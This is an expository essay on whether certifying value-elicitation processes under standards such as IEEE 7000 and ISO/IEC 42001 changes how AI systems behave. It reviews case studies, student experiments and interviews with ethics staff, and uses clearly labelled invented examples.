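# Whether certifying how values are elicited changes how an AI system behaves

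## What is certified and how an effect could be measured

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence can follow published standards for that work, and an outside firm can audit them and issue a certificate. Some of these standards describe how a company should learn what the people affected by a system value, and how it should use the answers in design and management. The certificate covers the company's process, not the AI system's behaviour. Researchers have seldom tested directly whether certification changes how the system behaves.

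Suppose two companies with similar engineers license the same underlying model, and each builds an assistant that answers patients' questions for a chain of clinics. One company interviews patients, nurses and carers about what matters to them, traces each answer to a design requirement, and pays an auditor to confirm that it did so. The other builds its assistant without these steps. A patient then types the same question about chest pain into both. If the certified process matters to that patient, the two assistants should behave differently, perhaps in how readily they send her to a doctor or in what they do with the details she typed. If they behave the same way, the process has improved the first company's records without changing its assistant.

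### Process standards and product standards

A product standard sets requirements for the thing on sale. A bicycle helmet must absorb a blow of a given force, and a laboratory can drop a weight on it to find out. A process standard says how an organisation must work, not what its product must do. The best-known example is ISO 9001, the quality management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In an explanatory note on ISO 9001 certificates, IAF and ISO warned that such a certificate does not imply a superior product, nor that the product itself meets any standard. (The IAF, the International Accreditation Forum, was then the worldwide association of the bodies that oversee certifiers.)

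Two process standards matter most for AI and values. The first is IEEE 7000-2021, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). It sets out a procedure for value elicitation, which means finding out in a structured way what the people affected by a system care about, and for turning the results into design requirements. In 2022, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted the same text through a fast-track procedure. Their edition, *Systems and software engineering — Life cycle management — Part 7000*, carries the number ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

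The other is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to manage AI. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI products can apply it, and the European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in March 2026.

Both standards state limits on what they can deliver. IEEE 7000 states that using it "cannot guarantee that the system as designed and subsequently built is ethical", because the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who use it. It does not prescribe which values are right, and it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy. ISO/IEC 42001 defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies a risk, and adds in a note that controls "may not always exert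 the intended or assumed modifying effect".

The two standards also differ in what they cover. IEEE 7000 applies to one system in a context that its builders know, such as a chat system for medical advice, which is one of the standard's own examples. IEEE acknowledges that the standard can be less usable for a generic product whose eventual use is not known. This limit matters for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their models end up in uses that nobody listed at the start. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, or part of one, and can cover many AI systems at once.

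### Who writes, who audits and who checks the auditor

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so no company can be "certified by ISO". ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. This body, called the certification body, is an outside firm that audits the client against the standard and issues the certificate. If its auditors find that the client does not meet a requirement, they record a nonconformity.

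The client has some influence over its certification, even though the process is described as independent. It chooses the certification body, and ISO advises clients to evaluate several first. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the client also sets the boundaries of its own management system, which shape the certificate's scope (the written statement of the activities, sites and products it covers). A company with ten AI products could include only one of them and still hold a genuine certificate.

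Accreditation bodies check whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which took over the IAF's role, now provides the common international framework. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). But accreditation is not compulsory. ISO notes that a certification body without it may still be reputable, which is fair, but it means that buyers can encounter two certificates to the same standard with different amounts of checking behind them.

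None of these roles is defined as including an outcome test, which measures what the product or organisation does rather than how its managers run it. Someone may well run such tests on the clinics' assistant, but a patient cannot tell from the certificate alone whether anyone has.

### What can be certified under IEEE 7000

People often say that a company "has" IEEE 7000, and the phrase can mean at least four things.

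The weakest claim a company can make is that it follows the standard, since use is voluntary and anyone can follow it in whole or in part. A claim of conformance is stronger, because it means meeting every mandatory requirement, marked in the text by the word "shall", without deviation. But a company can make this claim about itself without any outside review.

A third possibility is to certify a person. Austrian Standards, Austria's standards organisation, certifies people as Value-based Engineering Ambassadors, using the name that the standard's proponents give to its method. Under the rules, *Zertifizierungsprogramm P90* (April 2024), the certificate covers only an individual's competence. Candidates need relevant training or a year of relevant experience. They then answer 30 multiple-choice questions in an hour, half of them about a case study, with books and the internet allowed. The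 pass mark is 60 percent and the certificate lasts three years. Within nine months of the launch, 43 professionals held it, according to *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design*, an article from WU Vienna, where the vice-chair of the group that wrote IEEE 7000 teaches. The certificate is evidence that an employee knows the method, but not that the employer let her use it.

The fourth meaning, a certificate for an organisation or a product, is less clear. IEEE runs a separate scheme, CertifAIEd, with one certificate for professionals and another for products. For the product certificate, authorised assessors evaluate an AI system on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The City of Vienna holds a product certificate, as does the company Digicust, which the German testing firm TÜV SÜD assessed for about a year, ending in summer 2024. The trade outlet Euro Security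 reports in *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* that the scheme's criteria derive from IEEE 7000, but IEEE's own presentation of CertifAIEd does not mention the standard.

Even if the criteria do have that origin, CertifAIEd starts from four topics that IEEE fixed in advance, whereas IEEE 7000 leaves the project team, the stakeholders and the organisation's leaders to determine which values the system should serve. The clinics' patients might care most about something outside the four topics, such as being spoken to kindly. The product certificate also covers more than the product itself. IEEE's European office describes it as an assessment of "ethics governance" while the system is being designed and implemented.

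Neither scheme, then, certifies that a company's process conforms to IEEE 7000. The standard allows for such a certificate, since IEEE says that it lets organisations show their value choices to auditors and "potential certifiers". The standard uses the term "ethical value requirement" for a technical or organisational requirement derived from an elicited value. Such a requirement can include a measurable threshold, and in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (2022), Sarah Spiekermann, the vice-chair mentioned above, and Winkler suggest that these thresholds could later be used for certification and testing. That would come close to an outcome test, although the company's own team would have set the thresholds. Because accreditation is voluntary, some consultancy may already be selling audits against IEEE 7000 under its own name.

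Certification bodies audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, and ISO has written rules for these audits. But the standard requires much less value elicitation. The organisation must determine who its interested parties are, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address. Because neither standard combines detailed value elicitation with a working certificate, evidence on certified value elicitation has to be pieced together from separate evidence on eliciting values and on certifying management.

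### The chain from a stated value to a better outcome

In the example of the clinics, patients might tell the first company that they would rather hear plainly when to see a doctor than get a quick, reassuring answer. Six things must then happen for the certified process to benefit them.

1. *Values elicited.* The interviews reach the right people and bring this preference out.
2. *Decisions changed.* The team decides something it would not have decided anyway. If the engineers already planned cautious referrals, the interviews confirmed a plan and changed nothing.
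3. *System changed.* The decision takes hold in the assistant. With a trained model this is harder than adding a button, because an instruction to refer patients more readily may work on some questions and fail on others.
4. *Practice audited.* The auditor examines how the team works, and not only the documents that describe it.
5. *Audit truthful.* The auditor reports the shortcomings that the audit turns up, including to a client who would prefer a clean result.
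6. *Outcome improved.* The changed behaviour helps. An assistant that sends every patient with a cough to the emergency department has changed, and nobody is better off.

A break at any link removes the effect. Even if each of the six links had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). The 80% figure is invented, and real links are unlikely to be independent, since a company that interviews patients carelessly may also choose a lenient auditor.

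A company could elicit values, change its assistant and help its patients without being audited, in which case the benefit would come from the elicitation and not from the certificate. An audit contributes when a company expects it and therefore does work that it would otherwise skip. Companies have less reason to do that work once they learn that auditors do not look closely or do not report what they see. The result is symbolic adoption, which researchers also call decoupling, where the company holds the certificate but its daily practice stays the same.

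Patients could also benefit without any change in the assistant's answers. Ethical value requirements can be organisational, so the clinics might respond to their patients by hiring more nurses to take calls that the assistant passes on. A researcher who tested only the assistant would miss this benefit, and one who measured only patients' health could not conclude that the assistant had improved.

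### Telling an effect from a difference

If certified companies have better products or safer workplaces, the certificate may not be the reason, because well-run companies may find certification cheap and seek it out. A difference that comes from which organisations choose to be certified is a selection effect, while one that certification itself causes is a treatment effect. Selection can also bring in worse organisations. ISO points out that in some industries certification is a legal or contractual requirement, and there the certified group will include firms that wanted only to keep a customer.

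A common way to separate the two is difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed instead of where each group ended up. The figures below, invented for illustration, show annual injuries per 100 workers at firms that did and did not obtain a safety certificate.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified firms | 4.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| Other firms | 5.0 | 4.9 | −0.1 |

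Someone who looked only at the "after" column would see a gap of 1.7 injuries and might credit all of it to the certificate. But the certified firms were already ahead by 1.0 before they had one, and a certificate cannot cause a gap that predates it. Looking only at the certified firms' own fall of 0.8 is better, though still too generous, because injuries fell slightly at the other firms too. Difference-in-differences subtracts that shared movement:

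(3.2 − 4.0) − (4.9 − 5.0) = −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7

Without the certificate, the certified firms' injury rate should have fallen from 4.0 to 3.9 per 100 workers. It fell to 3.2, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 0.7 injuries per 100 workers.

The number 3.9 is a guess about something nobody observed. It depends on the assumption that the two groups' rates, even if they started at different levels, would have changed by the same amount had no firm obtained a certificate. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Suppose the certified firms' usual rate was 3.4, and they applied for the certificate because a bad year had pushed it up to 4.0. Their rate would probably have dropped back anyway, to about 3.3 after the shared fall of 0.1, and the true effect would be 0.1 instead of 0.7. Researchers guard against this by checking whether the groups' rates moved together in several earlier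 years. This check can reveal a bad comparison but can't rule one out, since a firm might hire an excellent safety manager in the same year it seeks the certificate.

The same reasoning applies to the two assistants. A researcher could put the same 500 patient questions to each of them before and after the first company's certification, and have doctors grade the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. But with only two companies, any other change at either one would look like an effect of the certificate. If the certified company also moved to a newer underlying model that year and its rival did not, the better answers might be due entirely to the new model.

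## How IEEE 7000 turns stakeholder values into requirements

IEEE 7000 gives its most detailed instructions for finding out what people value and changing decisions because of it. A team explores the system's context, elicits and ranks values, turns them into requirements, and designs the system to reduce risks to those requirements. Throughout the process, the team keeps a record that outsiders can inspect.

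Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate the method with a location tracker for a fashion shop. The retailer wants to use a phone app to locate older customers inside the shop so that it can serve them better. Students at WU Vienna analysed the idea as an exercise. The published accounts skip some steps, so parts of the example below are invented and labelled as such.

### Context, stakeholders and three questions

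The team begins with a concept of operations, a rough description of what the system is for, who uses it, where the data go and which outside services it depends on. For the tracker, an invented setup might include the app, ceiling beacons, another firm's cloud service, and a screen that shows staff who is waiting. The outside firm matters because it can undermine a value the retailer means to protect. For example, it could sell the movement data, and customers would blame the shop.

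In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) advise companies to include their direct partners in the analysis and to choose partners that open their systems to inspection. Small companies may not have that choice. The paper describes a telemedicine start-up with a five-person budget that needed a ready-made video service and might have had no say over how the supplier handled patients' data. A company that builds an assistant on a licensed AI model is in much the same position.

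Next the team lists the system's stakeholders. Direct stakeholders use or buy the system, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. In the shop, customers and sales assistants are direct stakeholders, and a shopper without a smartphone who now waits longer might be an indirect one (again invented). The list for the telemedicine start-up had 20 entries, including students who might want a sick note on exam day and young doctors with too little reputation to earn a good rating.

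Stakeholders and team members then answer three questions, each drawn from a school of moral philosophy. The sample answers about the tracker are invented.

- *Utilitarianism*, which judges by consequences: what good and harm would follow if many people used the system? Customers would find staff faster, but managers could also time every assistant's response.
- *Virtue ethics*, which looks at character: what would long use do to the people affected? Assistants might stop noticing who looks lost and wait for the app to summon them.
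- *Duty ethics*, which looks at principles: which personal principles does the system touch that people would want society to keep? Nobody should follow a person's movements without asking her.

If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a fourth question based on it. In the telemedicine case, the question about consequences produced the most ideas, and the question about character produced the most original ones, such as the worry that doctors who rate each other would become competitive and dishonest. As worded in 2022, the duty question covers the project team's own principles, so the list includes the team's convictions as well as the customers'.

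Proponents tell teams not to start from a ready-made list of values, and they use the tracker to illustrate why. In *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann (2021) reports that one group of students read a list that included privacy before analysing the tracker, and named privacy as the most important ethical issue. Another group had no list, but went to the shop and talked to older customers. These students concluded that help was the most important value, and that customers cared less about privacy once they got real help in exchange for their location data.

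This is weaker evidence against lists than it appears, because one group read a list without visiting the shop and the other visited without reading one. The visit alone could explain the result. A third group that read the list and then visited would have helped separate the two effects. Spiekermann also gives no group sizes. IEEE 7000 itself has an annex of "typical ethical values", according to the table of contents in the ISO/IEC/IEEE edition, so a team that reads the whole document has seen a list.

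### Grouping, completing and ranking the values

A specialist called the value lead guides the process and helps to sort the answers. A *core value* is central to the system in its context, and people usually want it for its own sake. A *value quality* (the standard's own term is "value demonstrator") is a concrete way in which a core value is upheld or harmed. In the shop, helpfulness is a core value, and its qualities include quick access to sales staff, easier orientation and time saved. If a customer said that the shop must not sell data about her movements, the value lead would file that under privacy, another core value.

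Much of this depends on the value lead's judgement. In the telemedicine case, the analysts counted how often stakeholders named each value and treated the most frequent ones as core. But Spiekermann and Winkler warn that counting can miss an essential value that few people mention. They advise the value lead to trust her own sense of what matters and then confirm the result with the stakeholders.

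Stakeholders also leave things out, so the team uses law and philosophy to fill in what is missing from each core value. For example, customers may object to the sale of their data, but few will think to ask for a copy they can take to another service, which is a right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values against seven criteria. For example, stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society, leaders should be able to accept responsibility for the ranking according to their own principles, and the organisation must not use people merely as a means to an end. When values conflict, Spiekermann and Winkler appeal to the philosopher Max Scheler's view that values have a natural order. In their example, respect outranks efficiency because people want respect for its own sake and efficiency only for what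 it brings. A manager who doesn't share this philosophy has little reason to accept the order.

The team also checks the ranking against the law and international agreements. In the shop, this can reverse the customers' preference. Spiekermann wrote in 2021 that the check puts privacy ahead of help, while the 2022 article says only that privacy might come first, or at least high enough for the system to comply. In the 2021 account, the top value is therefore privacy, which the students with the list had already named, but the team has also learned about helpfulness.

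The ranking can change the product. In a hypothetical case, a team that ranks helpfulness first might have the app track every customer continuously so that staff can approach anyone who seems lost, while a team that ranks privacy first might have it send a location only when the customer asks for help. If the team finds that the likely harm outweighs the good, Spiekermann says the company should not invest in the system.

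### From a core value to a control

The team writes one or more ethical value requirements for each pairing of a core value with a value quality. For example, informed consent is a quality of privacy, and the sample requirement in the 2022 article is that users can consent easily, using information that they can access immediately and that a layperson can understand. A help button only works if someone responds to it, so the retailer also has to hire enough staff. In the telemedicine case, none of the five sample requirements that Spiekermann and Winkler print is technical, so a company could meet them all without changing its software.

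The team then identifies *threats*, which could stop it from meeting each requirement, and *controls*, which are measures against those threats. If the possible harm is serious or a regulator demands it, the team also examines how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, uses this to decide how strong the controls should be, and documents the remaining risk. Spiekermann argued in 2021 that a rigorous threat analysis was excessive for a value such as help, and suggested that stakeholders discuss an early prototype instead.

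The value register records the whole chain using a numbering system. One full row for the tracker appears below, with each column of the register shown as a line.

| Column | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.1.1 | Invented |
| Core value | Helpfulness | Published example |
| Rank | Second, after privacy | Published example (2021 account) |
| Value quality | Quick and convenient access to sales staff | Published example |
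| Ethical value requirement | A customer can easily call a member of staff, who comes promptly | Invented |
| Threshold | Staff reach the customer within two minutes in 90% of calls | Invented |
| First threat | The customer cannot find the help function on her phone | Invented |
| Control | A big green help button in the app | Published example |
| Second threat | All the sales assistants are busy | Invented |
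| Control | The retailer hires enough staff to answer calls | Published example |
| Approved by | Head of shops, with signature | Invented |

After the launch, the retailer would time the calls. If staff took four minutes, or if lonely customers pressed the button for company, the team would return to the register and add a requirement or a control. Neither control in this row has to change how a trained model replies.

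### What the case studies found

Across three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. For the telemedicine start-up, students of innovation management found 54 distinct value violations the platform might cause and 63 positive values it might promote. The 2020 paper reports 214 negative effects and 253 positive ones for the same company, probably because it counts repeated mentions. The start-up's detailed business plan had listed 12 values. The three questions therefore prompt people to think of many values, but a long list may still be wrong, and a company can ignore it.

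*A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (Spiekermann-Hoff, Winkler and Bednar, 2019) describes a university's work with a telemedicine start-up from mid-2018 to early 2019. The start-up wanted patients to speak by video to a general practitioner, who would refer them to a specialist whom other doctors rated highly. The analysts sorted the answers they had collected into 14 core values and arranged these on a table with the chief executive. They recommended putting knowledge first, which would have meant building a platform where doctors help each other with difficult cases. The chief executive put equality first and chose a lean help desk that would refer any patient to a specialist, insured or not.

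Stakeholders had warned that ratings would breed rivalry and distrust among doctors, but by then the project was a year old and the chief executive did not want to hear it. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations and gave up the ratings only when they declined to cooperate. This account comes from the people whose advice he turned down. If it is right, the elicitation identified a real problem early but did not change his decision.

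Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that companies should use the method before they fix their business purpose, because managers are less willing to change that purpose afterwards. This advice is sensible, but a company that seeks a certificate for a product already on sale can no longer follow it. IEEE 7000 also applies to existing systems, but its proponents say that such a company must be ready to invest heavily.

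The method appears to have had a larger effect on Yoma, a UNICEF-supported platform for young people in Africa. *Digitale Ethik ist ein Weg, wie wir Technologie für die guten Zwecke* (2022), an article in the German engineering newspaper VDI Nachrichten, reports that the project began as an AI-driven system for recording talent and became a community platform for mutual support. Yoma's chief technology officer, Lohan Spies, estimated that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and said he would use it again.

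Such a large change of purpose is a real design decision and the best evidence in these cases that elicitation can matter. The percentage deserves less weight because nobody defined what it is a percentage of, and because Spies gave it in a debriefing interview that Spiekermann conducted. It also concerns how a team designs, so it doesn't show whether young people got more out of the platform.

The main evaluators of the method also helped write the standard. Spiekermann, the vice-chair, co-initiated the project and was the main author of its first drafts, and Winkler was a member of the working group. Their involvement doesn't necessarily mean they reported anything unfairly, but they chose the cases, guided the companies through the steps and decided what counted as success. Another team might have chosen differently at each point.

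### Applications by others

Outside applications since 2024 are few and come without measurements. The fullest description is IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, an interview with Svenja Schröder of the Austrian consultancy msg Plaut. Her firm is developing administrative software with an AI assistant for Austria's largest private education provider, and it ran workshops based on the standard. Schröder says the workshops revealed risks early and built trust with the client's works council, which represents employees. But the interview mentions no feature that the workshops changed, and both the firm and IEEE have an interest in promoting the standard.

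The encyclopedia article *Value-based engineering* lists a few more uses, including an ethical assessment of cultured meat and seafood. It also says that the City of Vienna announced in October 2024 that it would use the method to improve its citizens' portal and aim for at least one certification against IEEE 7000. Before granting one, an auditor would have to decide what counts as conformance in practice.

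The most informative recent work on an AI system is only partly independent, since Spiekermann is a co-author. In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025) studied a career-counselling chatbot that a European public employment service had built on ChatGPT. From 16,908 sessions in February and March 2024, they picked out 187 ethically sensitive conversations with 593 outputs. They grouped the faults into 32 ways the chatbot had undermined nine core values. Incorrect answers, for instance, undermined truthfulness. The chatbot also subtly reinforced gender stereotypes in its recommendations, even though it offered users a range of careers, as a rule against discrimination would demand.

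These researchers read what the system had told people, which nobody had done in the earlier case studies. But they used only the method's vocabulary, and only after the launch. Five researchers who knew the standard derived the values from the logs without consulting the jobseekers. The work shows that core values and their qualities are a workable way to classify a chatbot's faults. The researchers had no second chatbot to compare, so they could not tell whether the full process would have prevented those faults.

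Outside reviewers have been cautious. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the standard in the United Kingdom in May 2023. In the foreword to BSI's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the responsible British committee expresses reservations about the standard's usefulness on its own and notes that it had no opportunity to submit technical comments. It also urges caution because few organisations worldwide had used the standard. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) calls the IEEE 7000 series "highly developer-centric" and voluntary, and says it only partly covers deployment and monitoring.

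### What an auditor could check

An auditor visiting the retailer could start with the register, which should show who took part, where they disagreed, how the executives ranked the values and which of them signed. She could follow the numbers from each core value to its requirements and controls, and would easily spot any requirement without a control. She could also check beyond the register by opening the app to look for the green button, or by comparing the staff rota with the number of calls.

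Several choices would be harder for an auditor to fault. The retailer decides whom to invite, and if it invited only customers who enjoy using their phones, the register could still be complete. The value lead decides which values are core. The audit does not assess whether the values are the right ones.

The team also sets its own thresholds. The row above sets a limit of two minutes for help to arrive, but a retailer that is short of staff could write ten minutes instead and pass its own test, or it could avoid numbers entirely. In their 2020 paper, Spiekermann and Winkler require teams using their method to write ethical value requirements, but only recommend giving them minimum thresholds. The 2022 article accepts adjectives such as "easy" instead of figures, so a requirement could say that customers can "easily" call for help, which gives an auditor nothing to measure.

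Proponents reply that testable thresholds let someone check the finished system. This is a good answer to the charge that the register is mere paperwork, since anyone with a stopwatch could show that the retailer had broken its promise. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the retailer chose the promise. Spiekermann and Winkler suggest that companies agree on minimum standards with their stakeholders, because some companies will otherwise do as little as possible, as many do with website consent banners. That would help, provided the company has invited stakeholders who are likely to object.

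Spiekermann, herself a proponent, concedes in her 2021 article that nobody can measure ethical success precisely, partly because harm that never happened cannot be counted. The 2020 paper recommends that companies collect people's stories and experiences instead. It also proposes rating a company's "ethical maturity" by how many groups of core values its design addresses, and treats the register as proof that the engineers meant well. An auditor who followed that proposal would certify effort, and a retailer whose staff took ten minutes to reach a customer could still score well.

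## Whether eliciting values changes what designers decide

A complete value register helps the clinics' patients only if the work behind it changes what the team decides. The fullest attempt to test this for the method behind IEEE 7000 also comes from WU Vienna. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) compared what students noticed about a product before and after they analysed it ethically.

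### What the students noticed

The 71 participants were master's students in information systems. Twelve worked on an app that manages bicycle couriers, 24 on a fictitious smart teddy bear for children aged two to nine, and 35 on the telemedicine start-up's platform, which its chief executive presented in class. The telemedicine group worked in 17 pairs, with one student working alone, so the study has 54 sets of answers.

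Each student first wrote a product roadmap, a common planning tool that lists the features a product should gain over the coming years. A few weeks later, the students worked through the three questions about consequences, character and principles, in that order, for the same product. The researchers then sorted more than 2,000 ideas into categories. They counted an idea only the first time a student had it, so if a student wrote "privacy" in the roadmap and again later, the second mention didn't count.

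Bednar's dissertation, *Bridging ethics and technology design* (2023), covers the same data and adds the last row below.

| Average per student or team | In the roadmap | New in the ethical analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that involve a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Harmful effects | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Product features | 12.0 | 24.4 |

The kinds of ideas also changed. About 62% of the value ideas in the roadmaps were technical, such as ease of use or security, compared with 5% in the ethical analyses. In the ethical analyses, the students worried that couriers would pay less attention to their surroundings, or that a child who always played with a digital toy would become less creative. But they still largely overlooked the environment. Only 1% of the value ideas in these analyses concerned it, although one of the products was a toy full of electronics.

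### Order, teaching and instructions

None of the 54 roadmaps mentioned a harmful effect. This contrasts sharply with the ten harms that followed, but the study's design makes it hard to say what caused the difference.

Every student did the roadmap first. By the second task they had known the product for weeks, which may have raised the later count. But they had also used up their most obvious ideas, and repeated ideas were not counted. The fixed order could therefore have inflated or shrunk the difference, and only a group that did the tasks in reverse order could have shown which. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that they did not randomise the order and ask readers to treat their statistical tests with caution.

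A second complication is that the students had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning before the roadmap, and another six hours on ethical theory before the ethical analyses. The second set of results therefore reflects a short course as well as three questions, and a company that bought the standard but skipped the training might see a smaller effect. The students also earned course credit for both tasks and later sat an exam on them, which gave them a reason to write more.

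The instructions probably matter most. For the roadmap, students had to list the product's characteristics, the technology needed and the likely competitors. For the first ethical analysis, they had to list benefits and harms. Much of the increase from zero to ten may be because people name harms when asked. The researchers would have needed another group that answered a plain question, such as "what could go wrong?", to show that moral philosophy caused the increase.

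One result in the study hints at what such a group might have shown. The telemedicine teams had to list the platform's stakeholders before drawing up their roadmaps, which mentioned 3.9 stakeholder groups on average, against 1.4 for the courier app and 1.6 for the teddy bear. Bednar suggests that listing stakeholders first may broaden people's thinking whatever method they use. But the telemedicine roadmaps mentioned no harms either, so the students seem to have found what they were told to look for.

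This is a serious problem for the claim that ethical theories make designers more creative. It is a smaller problem for a process standard, because the standard itself includes the instruction to look for harms. If a company would never have looked for them on its own, then the standard caused it to notice the ones it found. The baseline is still a weakness, because a developer that already runs a risk assessment starts from a better position than a student with a roadmap and would presumably gain less.

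The study also left out a large part of value elicitation as IEEE 7000 describes it. No courier, parent or patient took part, so the students imagined what these people would care about. No one judged whether the ideas were sound. The researchers treated every value idea as potentially relevant, which is reasonable for measuring creativity but not foresight.

### Whether they would still invest

Bednar's dissertation comes closer to testing a real decision. After the roadmap and after each ethical analysis, the students said whether they would invest in the product. She repeated the exercise in 2021 with 31 new students, who all worked on the courier app.

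| Product and year | After the roadmap | After the ethical analyses | With the students' own improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier app and teddy bear, 2017 | About 90% would invest | Roughly 50–60% | Not asked separately |
| Telemedicine platform, 2018 | 13 of 18 teams | 11 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Courier app, 2021 | 21 of 31 students | 10 of 31 | 28 of 31 |

The fall in the first row is large and grew with each analysis, but it is hard to interpret because the 2017 students listed harms and suggested improvements in the same step. Bednar could not tell whether they were then judging the original product or the improved one. She separated the two steps in the later rounds.

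With the telemedicine platform, the analyses hardly moved anyone. Sixteen of the 18 teams found harms in all three analyses, yet willingness to invest in the original design slipped only from 13 teams to 11, and 15 teams chose to invest in the improved version. Six teams said yes every time. Bednar read the teams' explanations and found three ways of reasoning among those who invested:

- *Weighing.* Some teams compared the number of benefits with the number of harms, though their stated totals did not always match their own lists.
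- *Counting only the benefits.* One team listed 11 harms and eight benefits in its analysis of character, then justified investing by the care the service should take over privacy and quality. It did not explain why the harms, such as damage to patients' trust in doctors, mattered less.
- *Setting the analysis aside.* Other teams were convinced that the platform would transform health care, and invested for that reason.

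The two teams that refused every time were not much more responsive to their ethical findings. One doubted that patients would give up a trusted family doctor for an app. The other objected that the platform had no way to make money, and cited an ethical risk only once, when it feared patients would use the platform to get medication and sick notes.

Bednar suspects that the chief executive's live presentation won the teams over. This is plausible, and worrying, because companies will mostly use the method on products their own executives are keen to build. But the telemedicine round also differed from the first in its product, its instructions and its use of teams, so the presentation is only one possible explanation.

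In the 2021 follow-up, each student used just one of the three ethical questions. Eleven of the 31 turned against the courier app after the analysis, which suggests that a single question can change a stated decision. Bednar concludes that the question about duties makes people most critical, since only two of the eight students who used it would still invest, compared with four of 11 for consequences and four of 12 for character. These groups are far too small to support that conclusion, because if one more of the eight had said yes, the duty group would have been the most willing of the three to invest.

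The last column of the table shows that 28 students would invest once they could assume that their own improvements were in place, up from 21 at the start. (The text of the dissertation gives 27, but its chart and the figures for the three groups come to 28.) Bednar takes this as evidence that design changes based on values can reduce ethical risks and so support investment. Writing down a remedy may instead have reassured the students. Nobody built the improvements or checked whether they would prevent the harms, and the students risked no money. The follow-up also had no group that answered the investment question again without an ethical analysis in between, so some students may have changed their minds because they were asked twice.

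Even with these faults, the investment data are the best evidence that the three questions can change what a team decides as well as what it lists. They also suggest how a list can fail to affect the decision, because a team can identify harms, write them down and go ahead for unrelated reasons. An auditor would see no difference between its register and that of a team that had taken the harms seriously.

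### Reading a code of ethics

An earlier American experiment with random assignment found that showing people a code of ethics had no detectable effect on their decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

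The participants then faced 11 scenarios, most based on dilemmas developers had described online. In each, they could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure. In one scenario, they could either copy the company's code to a personal drive to work on it at home or stay late at the office. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or for professionals.

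In some scenarios, the code had little room to change decisions. Of the 34 students who did not see it, 32 already chose to stay at the office. The samples were also small. With about 50 professionals in each group, a rough calculation suggests that the experiment could reliably detect only a shift of at least 27 percentage points or so in a scenario that otherwise divided people evenly. In the scenario about collecting user data, 39% of the professionals without the code chose the first option, against 31% of those with it. The experiment can't show whether that gap was chance or a modest real effect, but it does make a large effect of the code unlikely.

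The study behind this result and the Vienna studies tested different things. McNamara and colleagues gave people a dilemma that someone else had already noticed and reduced to two options, and asked whether general principles would change their choice. Value elicitation is meant to work earlier, when a team has not yet noticed the dilemma and can still invent a third option. A developer who has never considered that phones might distract couriers gets little help from a rule to avoid harm, and more from a question about what long use of the app would do to a courier. Elicitation might therefore change decisions that a code does not. But the telemedicine teams had noticed the dilemmas for themselves and most of them still chose as before, so noticing a dilemma may not be enough to change a decision.

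A side result suggests that concrete cases may influence what designers decide. Two scenarios resembled real scandals, including Volkswagen's use of software that cut a car's emissions only during official tests. Nineteen students mentioned that scandal when asked about news stories, and none of them would have built the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were more willing to build it. Knowing the consequences may have deterred the nineteen, but the researchers did not assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already be more scrupulous.

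### Ethics reviews in companies

Studies that rely on students and questionnaires don't show what happens when a product has a launch date. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked 26 US-based employees who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies whether their work changed products. Ahlawat conducted the interviews between February and July 2023. The employees carried out reviews and risk assessments rather than IEEE 7000, but they also had to turn recorded concerns into design decisions.

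They had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. A company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures told one scientist, brought in three months before an important launch, that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The scientist also reported that product teams did not give ethics staff access to a version that matched what customers used, so the only effective way to audit the product was to write programs that collected data from it.

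Ethics reviews changed some products. At companies with mature procedures, teams had to pass a review before release, and reviewers could insist on essential fixes while postponing others. In the clearest case, an ethics team's main concern was that people might misuse a generative AI product, so it wanted the product to refuse certain sensitive requests and outputs. The product team regarded this capability as a selling point and kept it, but as a compromise it accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

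The interviewees' most effective argument was a legal one. A lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override reluctant executives. When ignoring fairness carried no legal risk and pursuing it would seriously hurt the product, one manager saw "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". This matters particularly for elicited values, which the law may not require. The clinics' patients, for example, may want an assistant that speaks to them kindly, but no regulator will fine the company if it doesn't.

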